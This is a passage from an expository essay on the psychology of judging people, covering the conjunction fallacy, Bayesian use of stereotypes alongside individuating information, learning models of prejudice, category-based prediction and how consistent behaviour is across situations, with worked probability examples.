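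In one example, Linda used to be an activist and is now either a bank teller or a social worker. Among former activists, two thirds of the tellers and nine tenths of the social workers are feminists. Because feminists are more common among the social workers, people picture a bank teller as someone who isn't a feminist. When they judge how probable "teller" is, they count only the third of tellers who match this picture. "Feminist teller" specifies that she is a feminist, so they count the other two thirds. They conclude that "feminist teller" is twice as probable as "teller", when in fact "teller" is one and a half times as probable as "feminist teller".

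The same thing can happen with the activist and conventional types. If you picture a conventional woman when you think of a bank teller, you count only the conventional tellers who fit the description, a probability of .0053. If you picture an activist when you think of a feminist teller, you get the higher probability of .0066. The character-type model avoids this error because it gives the types the same weights for both questions, whereas here the question changes which type you think of.

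The model also explains why the error disappeared when Tversky and Kahneman removed the description. Most tellers are conventional women, so if you know nothing about Linda, she would probably resemble the stereotype if she were a teller. The description makes that resemblance unlikely, but people still imagine the stereotypical teller when they judge how likely she is to be one.

A more detailed description can also seem more probable when it describes an event rather than a person. Tversky and Kahneman asked some students for the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. Others judged the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The first group's average was 2.2%, and the second's was 3.1%. According to Gennaioli and Shleifer, the word "flood" makes people think of storms, which seldom kill that many, and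 they don't think of earthquakes until someone mentions them.

This explanation seems strongest when people see only one of the statements. People who see "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" side by side are unlikely to forget that some tellers are feminists, yet 85% still made the error.

### Random errors

Costello and Watts argue that people follow the rules of probability but make random mistakes when they consult their memories. Suppose you remember 100 women like Linda, of whom two are bank tellers, and one of those two is a feminist. If you misread one memory in ten, you will count about 11.6 tellers on average, because you mistake some of the other 98 for tellers. A separate count of feminist tellers will average about 10.8. Each count typically varies by about three, so you will count more feminist tellers than tellers roughly four times in ten.

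In general, if you misread each memory with probability *d*:

average estimate = P + d × (1 − 2P)

This pushes low probabilities up and high ones down. It also predicts that conjunction errors will be most common when one part of the statement is improbable and the other is very probable, as with Linda. Other experiments have found this pattern.

Costello and Watts also tested a case where the mistakes should cancel out. By the rules of probability, P(A) + P(B) is equal to P(A and B) + P(A or B). When people estimated all four probabilities, the two sums were very close on average, although the separate estimates were biased. This would be hard to explain if people used an unrelated rule of thumb for each estimate.

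But if you misread memories equally often for both statements, you can't get them in the wrong order more than half the time. Costello and Watts reply that the rates above 80% come from confusing wording, and that better-controlled experiments usually find 50% or less. A harder problem for the simple version is that Toubia and colleagues found a higher *average* for "feminist teller" than for "teller", which that version never predicts. Costello and Watts accept that the assumption of equal noise is somewhat unrealistic.

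Zhu, Sanborn and Chater have a related theory in which people imagine a few cases and then move their estimate towards 50%, because they know that a small sample can mislead. If someone imagines ten women like Linda and none is a bank teller, adding one case for and one against gives an estimate of 1/12, or 8%. If they imagine only four women for the longer description and none fits, the same method gives 1/6, or 17%. So people could rate the more detailed statement as more probable on average if they imagine fewer cases for it.

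Many theories can be made to match the answers about Linda. Some researchers use the mathematics of quantum physics to build models where considering one question can change the answer to another. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) points out that the answers to a problem like this do little to constrain a model. Other kinds of problem are more useful for choosing between explanations.

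### Errors without a character

Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 doctors problems such as one about a 55-year-old woman with blood clots in her lungs after a gallbladder operation. The doctors ranked how likely she was to have various symptoms. Shortness of breath is typical of the condition, and partial paralysis is very unusual. On average, 91% of the doctors ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. They had a picture of the typical case but knew nothing about the patient's personality.

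The doctors probably did not misread the question. When the researchers asked 62 of them whether "the patient has symptom X" meant that she had only that symptom, 60 said no. In a separate group of 24 doctors who discussed their own errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

A tennis problem shows that people don't always report how well the evidence fits each outcome. In October 1980, after Bjorn Borg had won his fifth Wimbledon, 93 people imagined that he had reached the 1981 final. Of these, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. The evidence, that he had reached the final, has probability 1 whatever happens in the match, so it fits both outcomes equally well. The longer outcome sounds more like Borg because he wins. When another 56 people sorted possible results of the match by which statements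 they made true, almost all of them understood "lose the first set" and "but" in the ordinary way.

The die problem has no person in it at all. A die has four green faces and two red ones, and someone will roll it 20 times. You choose a sequence and win $25 if it comes up somewhere in the 20 rolls:

- RGRRR
- GRGRRR

GRGRRR is RGRRR with an extra G in front, so whenever GRGRRR comes up, RGRRR does too. The probability of getting RGRRR starting at any given roll is .0082, compared with .0055 for GRGRRR. But GRGRRR has a higher proportion of green, which makes it look more like the die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on GRGRRR. Only 2% chose a third option, GRRRRR, which is less likely still. The question didn't use the words "probability" or "and".

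In other problems, the two parts of the statement don't concern the same person. Costello and Watts describe experiments in which people often made the error about Bob being a bank teller and Linda being a feminist, or about imaginary aliens for whom they had no stereotype. In a pilot study, Mascarenhas asked about a random Scandinavian. People thought it more likely that "the individual has dark hair, and Norway has universal healthcare" than that the individual has dark hair. Their ratings of how typical the individual was didn't show this pattern, but Mascarenhas thought the typicality question was badly formed.

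People seem more likely to judge a detailed description more probable than one of its parts when the parts are connected. Tversky and Kahneman found that 58% of people thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question was about two different men, one who had had a heart attack and another who was over 55, 29% made the equivalent mistake. Random errors might explain much of the 29%, but the higher rate for one man seems to depend on age being a plausible cause of heart attacks.

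Adding a plausible motive to a claim about a person can have a similar effect. Students read about a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling who was under police investigation. Half of one group thought it more likely that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he was a drug addict. Another group judged the broader claim that he had killed an employee, with no motive given, and only 23% thought this more likely than that he was a drug addict.

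People may also find it harder to give up the error when they have a character in mind. When Tversky and Kahneman gave 88 students arguments for each answer to the die problem, 76% picked the correct one, compared with 35% for the Linda problem. The groups weren't perfectly matched, since the die students were at Stanford and the Linda students at the University of British Columbia. Tversky and Kahneman thought that dice and bets helped because they make people think about when each choice would pay off.

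## Combining a stereotype with facts about the individual

If you know which group someone belongs to and also know something she has done, Bayes' rule tells you how to use both. Your stereotype of the group supplies the prior odds that she has a trait. Individuating information, meaning facts about her in particular, supplies the likelihood ratio:

odds(trait | group, behaviour) = odds(trait | group) × [P(behaviour | trait, group) / P(behaviour | no trait, group)]

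Suppose 20% of the people in your company's sales department are free-riders, and 10% of the people in accounts are. In both departments, 80% of free-riders would miss a deadline without apologising and 20% of everyone else would, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Ivy from sales and Jon from accounts each do this once. The table shows how probable it is that each is a free-rider, for this and for weaker and stronger evidence:

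| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Ivy (sales) | Jon (accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | .20 | .10 |
| 4 (one missed deadline) | .50 | .31 |
| 20 | .83 | .69 |
| 500 | .99 | .98 |

Ivy and Jon did the same thing, but there is now an even chance that she is a free-rider, and he probably isn't one. If the evidence about both is the same, her odds of being one stay 2.25 times his however strong it gets. But with very strong evidence both probabilities are close to 1, so the department hardly matters. It matters most when the evidence is moderate, such as one missed deadline, which widens the gap between their probabilities from .10 to .19.

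If you exaggerate the difference between the departments and think, as in the earlier example, that 36% of salespeople and 5% of other people are free-riders, then after one missed deadline each, you would estimate the probability of being a free-rider as .69 for Ivy and .17 for Jon.

You could also do the calculation in the other order, as Solanki (2024) points out in *Testing Impression Formation from a Bayesian Perspective*. You would start with the proportion of people who miss deadlines that are free-riders, then treat Ivy's job in sales as new evidence. The answer is the same, so Bayes' rule gives stereotypes no special status.

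### Does one fact displace a stereotype?

In a 1980 experiment by Locksley and colleagues, described by Solanki, participants judged how assertive a man or a woman was. Some also read about something the person had done. Participants rated men as more assertive than women when they knew only the person's sex, or when the behaviour revealed little about assertiveness. When the behaviour was revealing, such as complaining to a store manager, they rated men and women about the same. Locksley and colleagues concluded that even a minimal amount of revealing information was enough to eliminate the effect of the stereotype.

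Equal ratings don't prove that people ignored the stereotype, though. Suppose you believe that 60% of men and 40% of women are assertive, and that complaining is stronger evidence of assertiveness in a woman because fewer unassertive women than unassertive men would complain. If the likelihood ratio is 2 for a man and 4.5 for a woman, Bayes' rule gives a .75 probability of being assertive for both.

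Rasinski and colleagues tested this in 1985 by repeating one of the experiments and asking participants for their own estimates of each quantity. The ratings showed the same pattern as before, but participants did think the behaviour revealed more about women. They also revised their judgments less than their own estimates implied they should, so there was no sign that they had given the stereotype too little weight.

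Later researchers varied how revealing the behaviour was. Krueger and Rothbart (1988) asked participants how aggressive a construction worker or a housewife was. The person had bought a bestselling author's latest book, complained to a store manager about a product, or beaten his or her child. According to Solanki, participants in this and similar experiments generally disregarded the group when they had information about the individual, and the researchers attributed this to how revealing the information was. Disregarding the group is harmless for the child-beater, since the evidence is overwhelming. It would be a mistake for the book buyer, because the purchase is no evidence of aggression and the group is all you have to go on.

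People seem to make this mistake to some extent. Fein and Hilton (1992), in *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward Individual Group Members*, studied how closely people's willingness to vote for a candidate followed their attitude to the candidate's party. Adding uninformative facts about the candidate weakened the connection, especially when the facts were of a kind that is usually informative. This resembles the answers about Dick, whose uninformative description led people to ignore the proportions of engineers and lawyers.

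Still, the usual finding is that clear facts about a person affect how others judge them much more than their group does. *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, a page from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, quotes a 1996 review by Kunda and Thagard that called the effects of such facts "massive". On this view, people use stereotypes roughly rationally, relying on them mainly when they know little about the individual. Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt (2018) nevertheless listed two basic questions as open: when relying on a stereotype makes judgements of people more accurate, and whether anyone ever really ignores facts about the individual.

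Solanki tried to measure how well people combine a stereotype with facts about an individual. In her first experiment, 590 students learned only which group each of 14 people belonged to and judged how likely each person was to have some trait. In the second, 540 students learned the group and a behaviour. For example, they judged how likely a woman who cried often was to be emotional. They also estimated what percentage of women are emotional, what percentage of emotional women cry often, and what percentage of all women cry often. Solanki put these three numbers into Bayes' rule and compared the result with the direct judgement. The correlation was .24 when students knew only the group, and .63 when they also knew the behaviour.

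The .63 correlation is limited support for Bayesian reasoning because Solanki averaged each student's answers before calculating it. It shows that students whose calculated answers were high overall also tended to give high direct judgements, but not that they combined the facts correctly for any one person. In the second experiment, students' estimates of how common the trait was in the group predicted their direct judgements almost as well (.625) as the full calculation did (.628). Most direct judgements were more than 20 points away from the calculated ones, and Solanki urges caution for this reason. Some calculated answers were impossible. For example, answers of 60%, 90% and 40% to the three questions would give a probability of 135%.

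### A network in place of a calculation

Kunda and Thagard also proposed in 1996 that people combine everything they know about a person at once, in a process more like a network settling into a stable state than a calculation. They explain the model in *Making Sense of People* (Thagard and Kunda, 1997). Each stereotype, trait and behaviour is a node. Positive links connect concepts that go together, such as "loving" and "kind", and negative links connect concepts that conflict, such as "loving" and "hateful".

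All the nodes start with the same small activation, such as .01, and the nodes for what you have observed get a strong boost. On each cycle, the program raises a node's activation if its positive links lead to active nodes, and lowers it if its negative links do. It keeps every value between −1 and 1. After many cycles the values stop changing, and the concepts above a threshold, such as 0, make up your impression.

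For example, "pushed someone" activates both "violent push" and "jovial shove", which suppress each other. For an observer who associates Black people with aggression, "Black" activates "aggressive", which strengthens "violent push" and weakens "jovial shove". The model therefore reproduces Sagar and Schofield's finding about pupils who bump into one another.

This differs from Bayesian updating because activations aren't probabilities and no part of the network is dedicated to representing base rates. The links also work equally in both directions, so a single link between "Irish" and "red-haired" has to represent both the probability that an Irish person is red-haired and the very different probability that a red-haired person is Irish.

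The network could also count a stereotype twice, because "aggressive" strengthens "violent push", which can strengthen "aggressive" in return. A Bayesian observer might also think a push was probably violent because of who did it, but she wouldn't then use that conclusion as new evidence about the person. Suppose aggressive people are four times as likely as others to push someone violently, and you see a push that may or may not have been violent. If the stereotype leads you to decide that it was violent, and you then treat that decision as evidence, you quadruple the odds that the person is aggressive without learning anything new.

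Thagard and Kunda's model treats all information alike. They were mainly arguing against serial models, in which people try a stereotype first and consider individual facts only if the stereotype doesn't fit or they are motivated to look further. They support their model with an experiment in which a construction worker and an accountant each failed to react to an insult. Participants rated the two men as equally unaggressive, but still thought the construction worker was more likely to punch or curse. In the model, the construction worker's meek behaviour cancels "aggressive" but leaves "working class" active, and "working class" is separately linked to punching and cursing.

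A Bayesian model can also explain this result if it includes more than one trait. In such a model, the man's job still affects what you expect him to do after you have rated his aggressiveness. The result is harder to explain with any theory in which people reduce a man to one trait and predict everything he does from it.

Thagard and Kunda's program, IMP, simulated most of the main findings about stereotypes and individuating information. But its links represent what observers already believe, so modellers can set them quite freely, and matching known findings is a fairly easy test. The model also covers only quick, automatic impressions. It doesn't explain how someone corrects a first impression after remembering that the other person is at a job interview, or how an unprejudiced person resists a stereotype that comes to mind.

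### Learning from experience

So far the observer has had all the facts at once. In ordinary life you get to know Ivy over months, and a stereotype might affect how much you learn from each thing she does.

Schultner, Stillerman and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission of societal stereotypes to individual-level prejudice through instrumental learning*, tested this with a game. Participants read that one group came from a rich, safe place and seemed honest and generous to others, and that another came from a poor place with a lot of crime and seemed hostile and dishonest. In each of 160 rounds, they then chose between a member of each group and found out whether that person had shared a point. They earned money for choosing well. Each group had four members, who shared 70%, 60%, 40% and 30% of the time, so the groups were equally generous on average.

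Afterwards, participants chose one member from every possible pair of members from different groups. They had learned who shared more, but they also favoured the group with the good description. This happened in all six experiments in which people played the game themselves, each with 61 to 154 participants.

The researchers fitted several models to the choices. In all of the learning models, a player keeps an estimate of how rewarding each person is and adjusts it after every result:

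new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

Suppose you expect a man to share 30% of the time, and he shares (a result of 1). Your estimate rises to .44 with a learning rate of .2, but only to .37 with a learning rate of .1. The best model gave the two groups different starting estimates and different learning rates. People started with low expectations of the negatively described group and didn't raise them enough when its members shared. A model with the same starting bias but one learning rate for both groups fitted less well. That model is closer to using the stereotype as an ordinary prior.

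In one experiment, researchers told participants that the descriptions were unreliable stereotypes. Participants had to pass a quiz showing they understood that they should choose based on individual behaviour, but they still favoured the group that was described favourably. People who only watched a previous player's choices, without ever reading the descriptions, developed the same preference.

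But the bias didn't appear in every decision. After one of the experiments, participants decided how much of their winnings to entrust to each player. They gave more to the players who had shared more, and a player's group had no statistically reliable effect on the amount. The researchers think people can keep a stereotype out of a deliberate decision more easily than out of what they learn from rewards. The time limit could also explain some of the difference, because participants had two seconds to choose in the main game and no limit in this later decision.

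Schultner and colleagues found that people learned too little from behaviour that contradicted a bad reputation. Li, Daunizeau and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast bias, not confirmation bias, shapes daily impression updating*, found almost the reverse, that people give more weight to information that conflicts with their existing impression (contrast bias). They had expected people to give more weight to information that fits it (confirmation bias).

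Participants, 86 in one study and 97 in another, read a few facts a day for six days about a virtual employee and a vacation house, and rated both daily. In the second study, some read about an employee who did only good things for two days and then got steadily worse. After five days they had read nine good facts and six bad ones, so weighting the facts equally would give a rating of 60 out of 100. In the model that fitted best, at its average setting, bad facts about this employee counted nearly four times as much as good ones, which gives a rating of about 28. When the employee started badly, good facts counted about 2.4 times as much as bad ones. The bias was about as strong for the house, so it doesn't depend on judging a person.

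This may be less of an error than it seems. The Bayesian benchmark assumes that the employee has a fixed character and that the order of the facts doesn't matter. If you think people can change, you should rate someone who did well on Monday and badly every day since Thursday lower than a simple count suggests, because he is probably getting worse. A model in which people simply gave more weight to recent facts fitted worse, but giving recent facts more weight isn't the same as noticing a trend. The researchers developed their final models after seeing that the data from the first study didn't fit their predictions, although the second study produced the same pattern.

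The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Li and colleagues told participants nothing about the employee's group, and the best model had no prior. They note that people who start with expectations might behave differently. Someone with a stereotype may underrate the first few facts that contradict it, while someone whose impression comes from the person's own behaviour is struck when that behaviour changes.

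### Accurate and fair

Even if you have the right figures for sales and accounts, Ivy could reasonably object to your conclusion. Out of 100 people in sales, 32 will miss the deadline, and 16 of those aren't free-riders. Out of 100 in accounts, 26 will miss it, and 18 of those aren't free-riders. Suppose you refuse to share a project with anyone who has more than a 40% chance of being a free-rider. You would turn away the 16 innocent salespeople because of their colleagues, but not the 18 innocent accountants, though all of them missed the deadline. Your probabilities are accurate, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine whether it is fair to act on them.

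People seem to object strongly when someone else combines a stereotype with facts about an individual. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) asked 199 people about a man and a woman who had each performed surgery. Nurses do some minor surgery and doctors are more often men, so the man is somewhat more likely to be a doctor. But 93% of participants said the two were equally likely to be doctors. They then read that "person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor, and on average rated that statement 2.28 out of 7 for how fair, just, accurate and intelligent it was.

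In another study, participants could give person X some of a 30-cent bonus. They gave 4 cents on average if X had favoured the man and 10 cents if X had said the chances were equal.

When people estimated the probabilities themselves, they did much the same as person X. Participants imagined a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and said how likely each was to be the doctor. They then learned that one of them had performed surgery and answered again. These are the average answers, with what Bayes' rule gives for the participants' own estimates:

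| Who performed surgery | Chance of being the doctor, before | After | After, by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | 69% | 86% | 88% |
| The woman | 30% | 78% | 72% |

Each participant learned about only one of the two people, so nobody had to rank a man above a woman directly. Cao and colleagues emphasise how close the answers are to Bayes' rule. But the gap between the man and the woman was 8 points, about half the 15 points it should have been under that rule, so people did lean towards equality.

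Some participants may have had a good reason to say "equally likely". Someone who believes that only doctors perform surgery should be certain that both the man and the woman are doctors. In the hospital study, fewer than 41% of people gave estimates that implied this belief, so it can't account for the 93%. A group of 348 people did both tasks. They thought that a man who had talked to air traffic control during a flight was more likely to be the pilot than a woman who had (90% against 68%). Later, 79% of them said that the man and the woman who performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors, and on average they rated person X's statement below the midpoint.

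Cao and colleagues suggest another explanation for this apparent hypocrisy. Both a sexist and a statistician might say what person X said, and participants may think there are more sexists than statisticians. If so, they are using a base rate to judge X's character from one remark. The reaction also depends on the job. For butchers, firefighters and construction workers, at least a third of people agreed that the man was more likely to have the job, and ratings of X were close to neutral. The share of men is about the same among butchers as among doctors, so base rates alone don't explain the difference.

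The law sometimes puts fairness first. Cao and colleagues note that it is illegal to use group membership to assess guilt in a criminal trial, though judges and jurors may still do it in their heads.

Accuracy and fairness can require the same judgement. In experiments the same researchers had published in 2017, with 5,138 participants in all, both required people to ignore the group. A charity invites medical professionals to an event based only on whether they are doctors or nurses, and doctors are more likely to be invited. Men are more often doctors, so if you know only someone's sex, a man is more likely to be invited than a woman. But if you know that someone is a nurse, also knowing their sex doesn't help you predict whether they'll be invited.

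Participants used gender anyway. On a seven-point scale, they rated a female nurse's chance of an invitation at 5.58 and a male nurse's at 3.70. They rated a male doctor's chance at 6.18 and a female doctor's at 4.36. The researchers called this base-rate intrusion and also found it for race, nationality and age.

The pattern among the nurses is odd, because if people had favoured the sex that gets more invitations, they would have preferred the male nurse. They may have answered a different question, which is whether a nurse at the event is more likely to be a man or a woman. Most nurses are women, so a woman would be more likely. Or they may have judged how well each person fitted the job, which would be another case of representativeness.

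In a later experiment with 411 people, the researchers removed the statements that more men would be invited and that men are more often doctors. They also described each person as a particular individual, to make clear which facts participants already knew. The male and female nurses then received nearly equal ratings (4.46 and 4.61), as did the male and female doctors (5.76 and 5.51). Making only one or two of these changes reduced the error but didn't remove it.

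## From character type to behaviour

Even if you judged everyone's type perfectly, you could still make mistakes in the last step of the character-type model, which is predicting what people of each type will do. For example, you might save effort by considering only the most probable type, or by assuming that people of a given type behave the same way everywhere.

### Predicting from one type

In experiments reported by Chen, Ross and Murphy in *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Category-Based Induction*, participants read a story about a man who was probably an estate agent but might have been a burglar or, in another version, a cable repairman. They then judged how likely he was to pay attention to how sturdy a house's doors were. Burglars care about doors more than cable repairmen do, so participants should have given higher estimates in the burglar version if they considered both possibilities.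 The paper reports that in most conditions they considered only the possibility that he was an estate agent.

A lack of difference between two groups is weak evidence about how any one person reasons. Murphy and Ross, in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, therefore used a task in which each answer shows whether the person used one category or several. Participants look at drawings by several children. Two of the children, Federico and Cyrus, have drawn squares (I have put stripes in place of one of the colours):

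| Child | Black squares | Striped squares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federico | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cyrus | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 7 | 4 | 11 |

Someone finds a new square, and you have to guess whether it is black or striped. Federico probably drew it (7 out of 11, or 64%), and most of his squares are striped. But Cyrus may have drawn it, and all of his squares are black, so the probability that it is black is .64 × 3/7 + .36 × 1 = .64.

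In one experiment with these displays, only 30% of answers matched what you would get by combining the children. Of the 47 participants, 22 consistently used one child and 7 consistently used both. Participants put the chance that it was Federico at about 65%, so they knew they might have the wrong child. Murphy, Chen and Ross, in *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, estimated how many of the "combined" answers were mistakes, such as miscounting, and concluded that people actually combine categories only about 25% of the time.

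People predicted from one child's drawings alone even when they had no reason to prefer that child. In another experiment, two children were equally likely to have drawn the new figure, and participants gave the child they chose a 50.5% chance on average. They still based about half of their predictions on that child's drawings alone. When one child's drawings were above the other's on the page, 14 of 16 participants chose the child whose drawings were on top.

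Asking people about an unlikely category can also make them rely on it. Murphy and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that a particular child had drawn a figure, and explained that asking about a child didn't mean he was likely to have drawn it. When the child had drawn nothing like the figure, participants correctly put the probability at about 2%, but 10 of the 20 then predicted the figure's other features from that child's drawings.

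Johnson, Kim and Keil (2016), in *Explanatory Biases in Social Categorization*, tested whether people do the same with social groups. Participants read about Taylor, a business-minded and liberal person in an invented country. Taylor could belong to a religion whose members were known for both traits, or could belong to an ethnic group known for being business-minded and have a job whose members were known for being liberal. On average, participants gave the religion a probability of 61.5% and the combination of ethnicity and job 38.5%.

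They also learned how often people in each category were formal, and estimated the probability that Taylor was:

| People of the likelier category are formal | People of the less likely category are formal | Average estimate for Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| Usually | Occasionally | 65.4% |
| Occasionally | Occasionally | 57.1% |
| Occasionally | Usually | 56.6% |

Only the more likely category affected the estimates, although participants had given the other one a probability of more than a third. A second experiment, with physical traits, had the same result (68.2%, 58.8% and 59.0%).

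This is probably the closest evidence that people predict from a single character type, but it isn't decisive. If participants had weighted the categories correctly, the 8.3-point effect of the likelier category would imply an effect of about 5 points for the other one, which would be hard to detect with the 49 people in this analysis. Participants also seem to have found "occasionally" ambiguous, since they put the chance that Taylor was formal at 57% even when people in both categories were occasionally formal.

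If you use only one type, how you choose it matters more. In another of these experiments, participants heard that Taylor was hard-working, but not whether Taylor was humorous. One group was known for being hard-working, and an equally common group for being both hard-working and humorous. Taylor was equally likely to belong to either group, but participants leaned towards the first. Johnson and colleagues think people assume a trait is absent when nobody has mentioned it. So you might reject the right type because you haven't yet seen some of the behaviour you associate with it.

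### When people combine types

People combine categories much more often if they have to estimate the probability of each one. In the drawings task, they combined categories in 69% of answers when they wrote down a probability for every child, compared with 34% when they wrote one only for the most likely child. But telling people the probabilities didn't help, and Ross and Murphy found in *Category-based predictions* that emphasising the category's uncertainty didn't help either.

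Murphy and colleagues think that people who work out a category's probability keep that category in mind while making the prediction. They doubt that the calculation reminds people of a general rule about combining categories. When they asked people to choose the best of several written explanations for a prediction, 45% of the choices used only the likeliest child and 35% combined the two.

People can also combine predictions from more than one category when they react quickly with a physical movement. Chen and colleagues taught people four categories of moving shapes and then had them catch the shapes with a cursor. A square probably came from a category in which half the squares moved towards 1 o'clock and half towards 5 o'clock, but it might have come from one in which every shape moved towards 1 o'clock. Someone who used only the likelier category would place the cursor at 3 o'clock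 on average, while someone who used both would place it 20 degrees closer to 1 o'clock.

People with less time to prepare moved it by 16.8 degrees and people with more time by 6.4, though the difference could have been chance. When people predicted the direction in words and without time pressure, they didn't combine the categories correctly. They seem to have learned about both categories but not used both when they had time to think. These experiments didn't test judgments of people, but if the same applies to character types, your immediate reaction to a stranger could take account of several types even if you mention only one when you explain it.

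Danger may also affect which categories people consider. *Influence of Emotionally Charged Information on Category-Based Induction* reports that people took a less likely category into account when it was threatening, but not when it was neutral. So you may consider the small chance that a stranger is violent but ignore the equally small chance that he is unusually kind.

### Leaving out the situation

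Even the right type is a poor guide to behaviour if you ignore the situation. In an experiment by Darley and Latané, participants talked to one another over an intercom from separate rooms. One of the voices was a recording of a man who seemed to have a seizure. *The Effects of the Situation* describes how he became louder and more incoherent, asked for help and then went quiet. Participants who thought several other people could hear him were often slow to help, or didn't help at all.

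Nisbett and Borgida (1975) told some students that only 4 of 15 participants had helped immediately and that 6 had never helped. The students then watched short interviews, supposedly with two of the participants, who seemed like ordinary, decent people, and guessed what each had done. Students who knew the results made much the same guesses as students who didn't, and generally expected both people to have helped quickly.

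If the two people were chosen at random from the 15, each had a 27% chance of having helped immediately. To raise that to 80%, the interview would have to be 11 times as probable for someone who helped immediately as for someone who didn't. A bland conversation about hobbies and plans can't be such strong evidence.

Students in another group learned that the two people in the interviews had not helped, but not what the other participants had done. They guessed, fairly accurately, that most of the others hadn't helped either. Perhaps people who hear that 11 strangers were slow to help can assume that the strangers were a less caring type, but hearing that two nice people didn't help makes them change their minds about what nice people do in that situation.

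As with the engineers and lawyers, participants may have doubted that the experimenters chose the two people at random. Wells and Harvey (1977) found that people relied more on what most others had done when they had reason to think the sample was representative. So people sometimes use this kind of information, but don't seem to do so readily.

It may also be hard to teach people to think about situations. Pietromonaco and Nisbett (1982), in *Swimming Upstream against the Fundamental Attribution Error*, had people read about an experiment by Darley and Batson, in which seminary students in a hurry were much less likely to stop and help a man slumped in a doorway. Reading about it only weakly affected their predictions about similar situations.

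### How consistent people are

Leaving out the situation would matter less if people behaved consistently. Kunda and Nisbett (1986) asked people, for example, how likely Jane is to be more honest than Jill on one occasion if she was more honest on the previous one. People greatly overestimated how consistent this kind of behaviour is. They were much more accurate about abilities, such as performance in sports or on tests.

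People may find it easier to reason statistically about abilities than about traits such as friendliness, because they can count goals or correct answers and luck obviously affects these. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) found that people are more likely to reason statistically when the role of chance is clear and they understand what they are sampling from. It is harder to say what counts as one unit of friendliness, or how many chances to be friendly someone had.

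Other researchers think people do better than this. In the 1980s, Epstein and Teraspulsky, among others, concluded that people estimate how consistently others behave across situations with substantial accuracy. Semin and Krahe (1988), in *Explaining perceived cross-situational consistency*, asked whether people make these estimates by intuitive statistics or from the meanings of words. For example, if "friendly" and "talkative" have similar meanings, you might expect friendly and talkative behaviour to go together without having noticed that they do.

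The dispute about how consistently people actually behave goes back to Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968). Mischel concluded that measures of a person's traits rarely correlated above about .30 with what the person did in a particular situation. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is an unreliable measure, like a single question on an exam. When he averaged people's behaviour over many days, the average for one set of days predicted the average for another much better than one day predicted another.

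Both of them could be right, because averaging removes a lot of the noise. Suppose that any two friendly or unfriendly acts by the same person have a correlation of .15. Statisticians can then work out how well different amounts of evidence predict different amounts of behaviour:

| What you have seen | What you are predicting | Correlation | Chance that the friendlier of two people is friendlier again |
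|---|---|---|---|
| One act | One act | .15 | 55% |
| Average of 25 acts | One act | .35 | 61% |
| Average of 25 acts | Average of 25 more acts | .82 | 80% |

(The last column assumes that the scores follow a bell curve.)

So you could be right that Jane is friendlier than Jill and still do only a little better than a coin toss at predicting which of them will be friendlier at tonight's party. Westra, in *Getting to know you*, compares traits to climate and single acts to weather. Krahe, in *Personality and Social Psychology*, similarly thinks that trying to predict exactly what each of several people will do in a given situation would be hopeless, but that a person's behaviour in general isn't entirely unpredictable.

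But averaging doesn't settle the argument, because someone can be very consistent over time in one kind of situation and still behave differently in others. In 1982 Mischel and Peake reported that college students' conscientious behaviour was fairly stable across occasions of the same kind, but only weakly related across different kinds of situation. A student who always takes careful notes may always have a messy room. Averaging the two gives a reasonable measure of how conscientious she is overall, but a bad prediction of either.

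In 1995, Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that these differences are part of a person's character, and that each person has a stable profile of "if this situation, then this behaviour" patterns. Their evidence included observations of children at a summer camp. Some were regularly aggressive when another child teased them, and others when an adult warned them.

Suppose one child gets aggressive 40% of the time when other children tease him and 10% of the time when adults warn him, and for another child the figures are reversed. If both situations are equally common, each child is aggressive 25% of the time on average. If you knew only this average, you would predict 25% for each child in each situation, and every prediction would be off by 15 percentage points.

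The character-type model can represent these profiles because its last step predicts what a type does *in a given situation*. A type could be "the child who can't bear being teased" instead of "the aggressive child". But so many probabilities are hard to learn. With 5 types and 20 kinds of situation, you would need 100 probabilities for a single behaviour, and you might see most of the combinations rarely or never.

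### Is the correspondence bias an error?

People may also neglect the situation when they make the reverse inference, from behaviour to character, which psychologists call the correspondence bias. In the best-known demonstration, by Jones and Harris in 1967, students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro. Some heard that an instructor had assigned the writer's side. They still thought the writer tended to agree with the essay, though less than if the writer had chosen freely. Jones and Harris considered this illogical, because the instruction was enough to explain the essay.

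Walker and colleagues argue that an assigned essay is still some evidence of its writer's views, because not everyone follows instructions. In one study, fewer than 70% of students agreed to write an essay in favour of a controversial school policy. Suppose that half of students support Castro, and that 95% of supporters but only 75% of opponents would write a pro-Castro essay when told to. The probability that the writer of such an essay is a supporter is then .95 / (.95 + .75) = .56. If students could choose which side to take, and 95% of supporters but only 5% of opponents wrote a pro-Castro essay, the probability would be .95. The assigned essay is therefore much weaker evidence than the chosen one.

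In one model, the log odds of an act are the sum of two numbers, one for the person and one for the situation. Suppose a museum visitor has a 73% chance of donating when nobody is watching, which is log odds of 1. If a guard's presence adds 1.5, her chance rises to 92%. An observer who sees her donate can use Bayes' rule to estimate how generous she is.

An observer's estimate of a donor's generosity should depend on how much pressure she was under to donate. Suppose that visitors' generosity averages 0 and that about two thirds of them are between −1 and 1. The observer should estimate a donor's generosity at about 0.39 if there was no pressure, 0.75 if the donation jar was missing and she gave anyway, and only 0.08 if the staff made her feel guilty. The estimate reaches 0 only if the pressure is so strong that everyone would donate.

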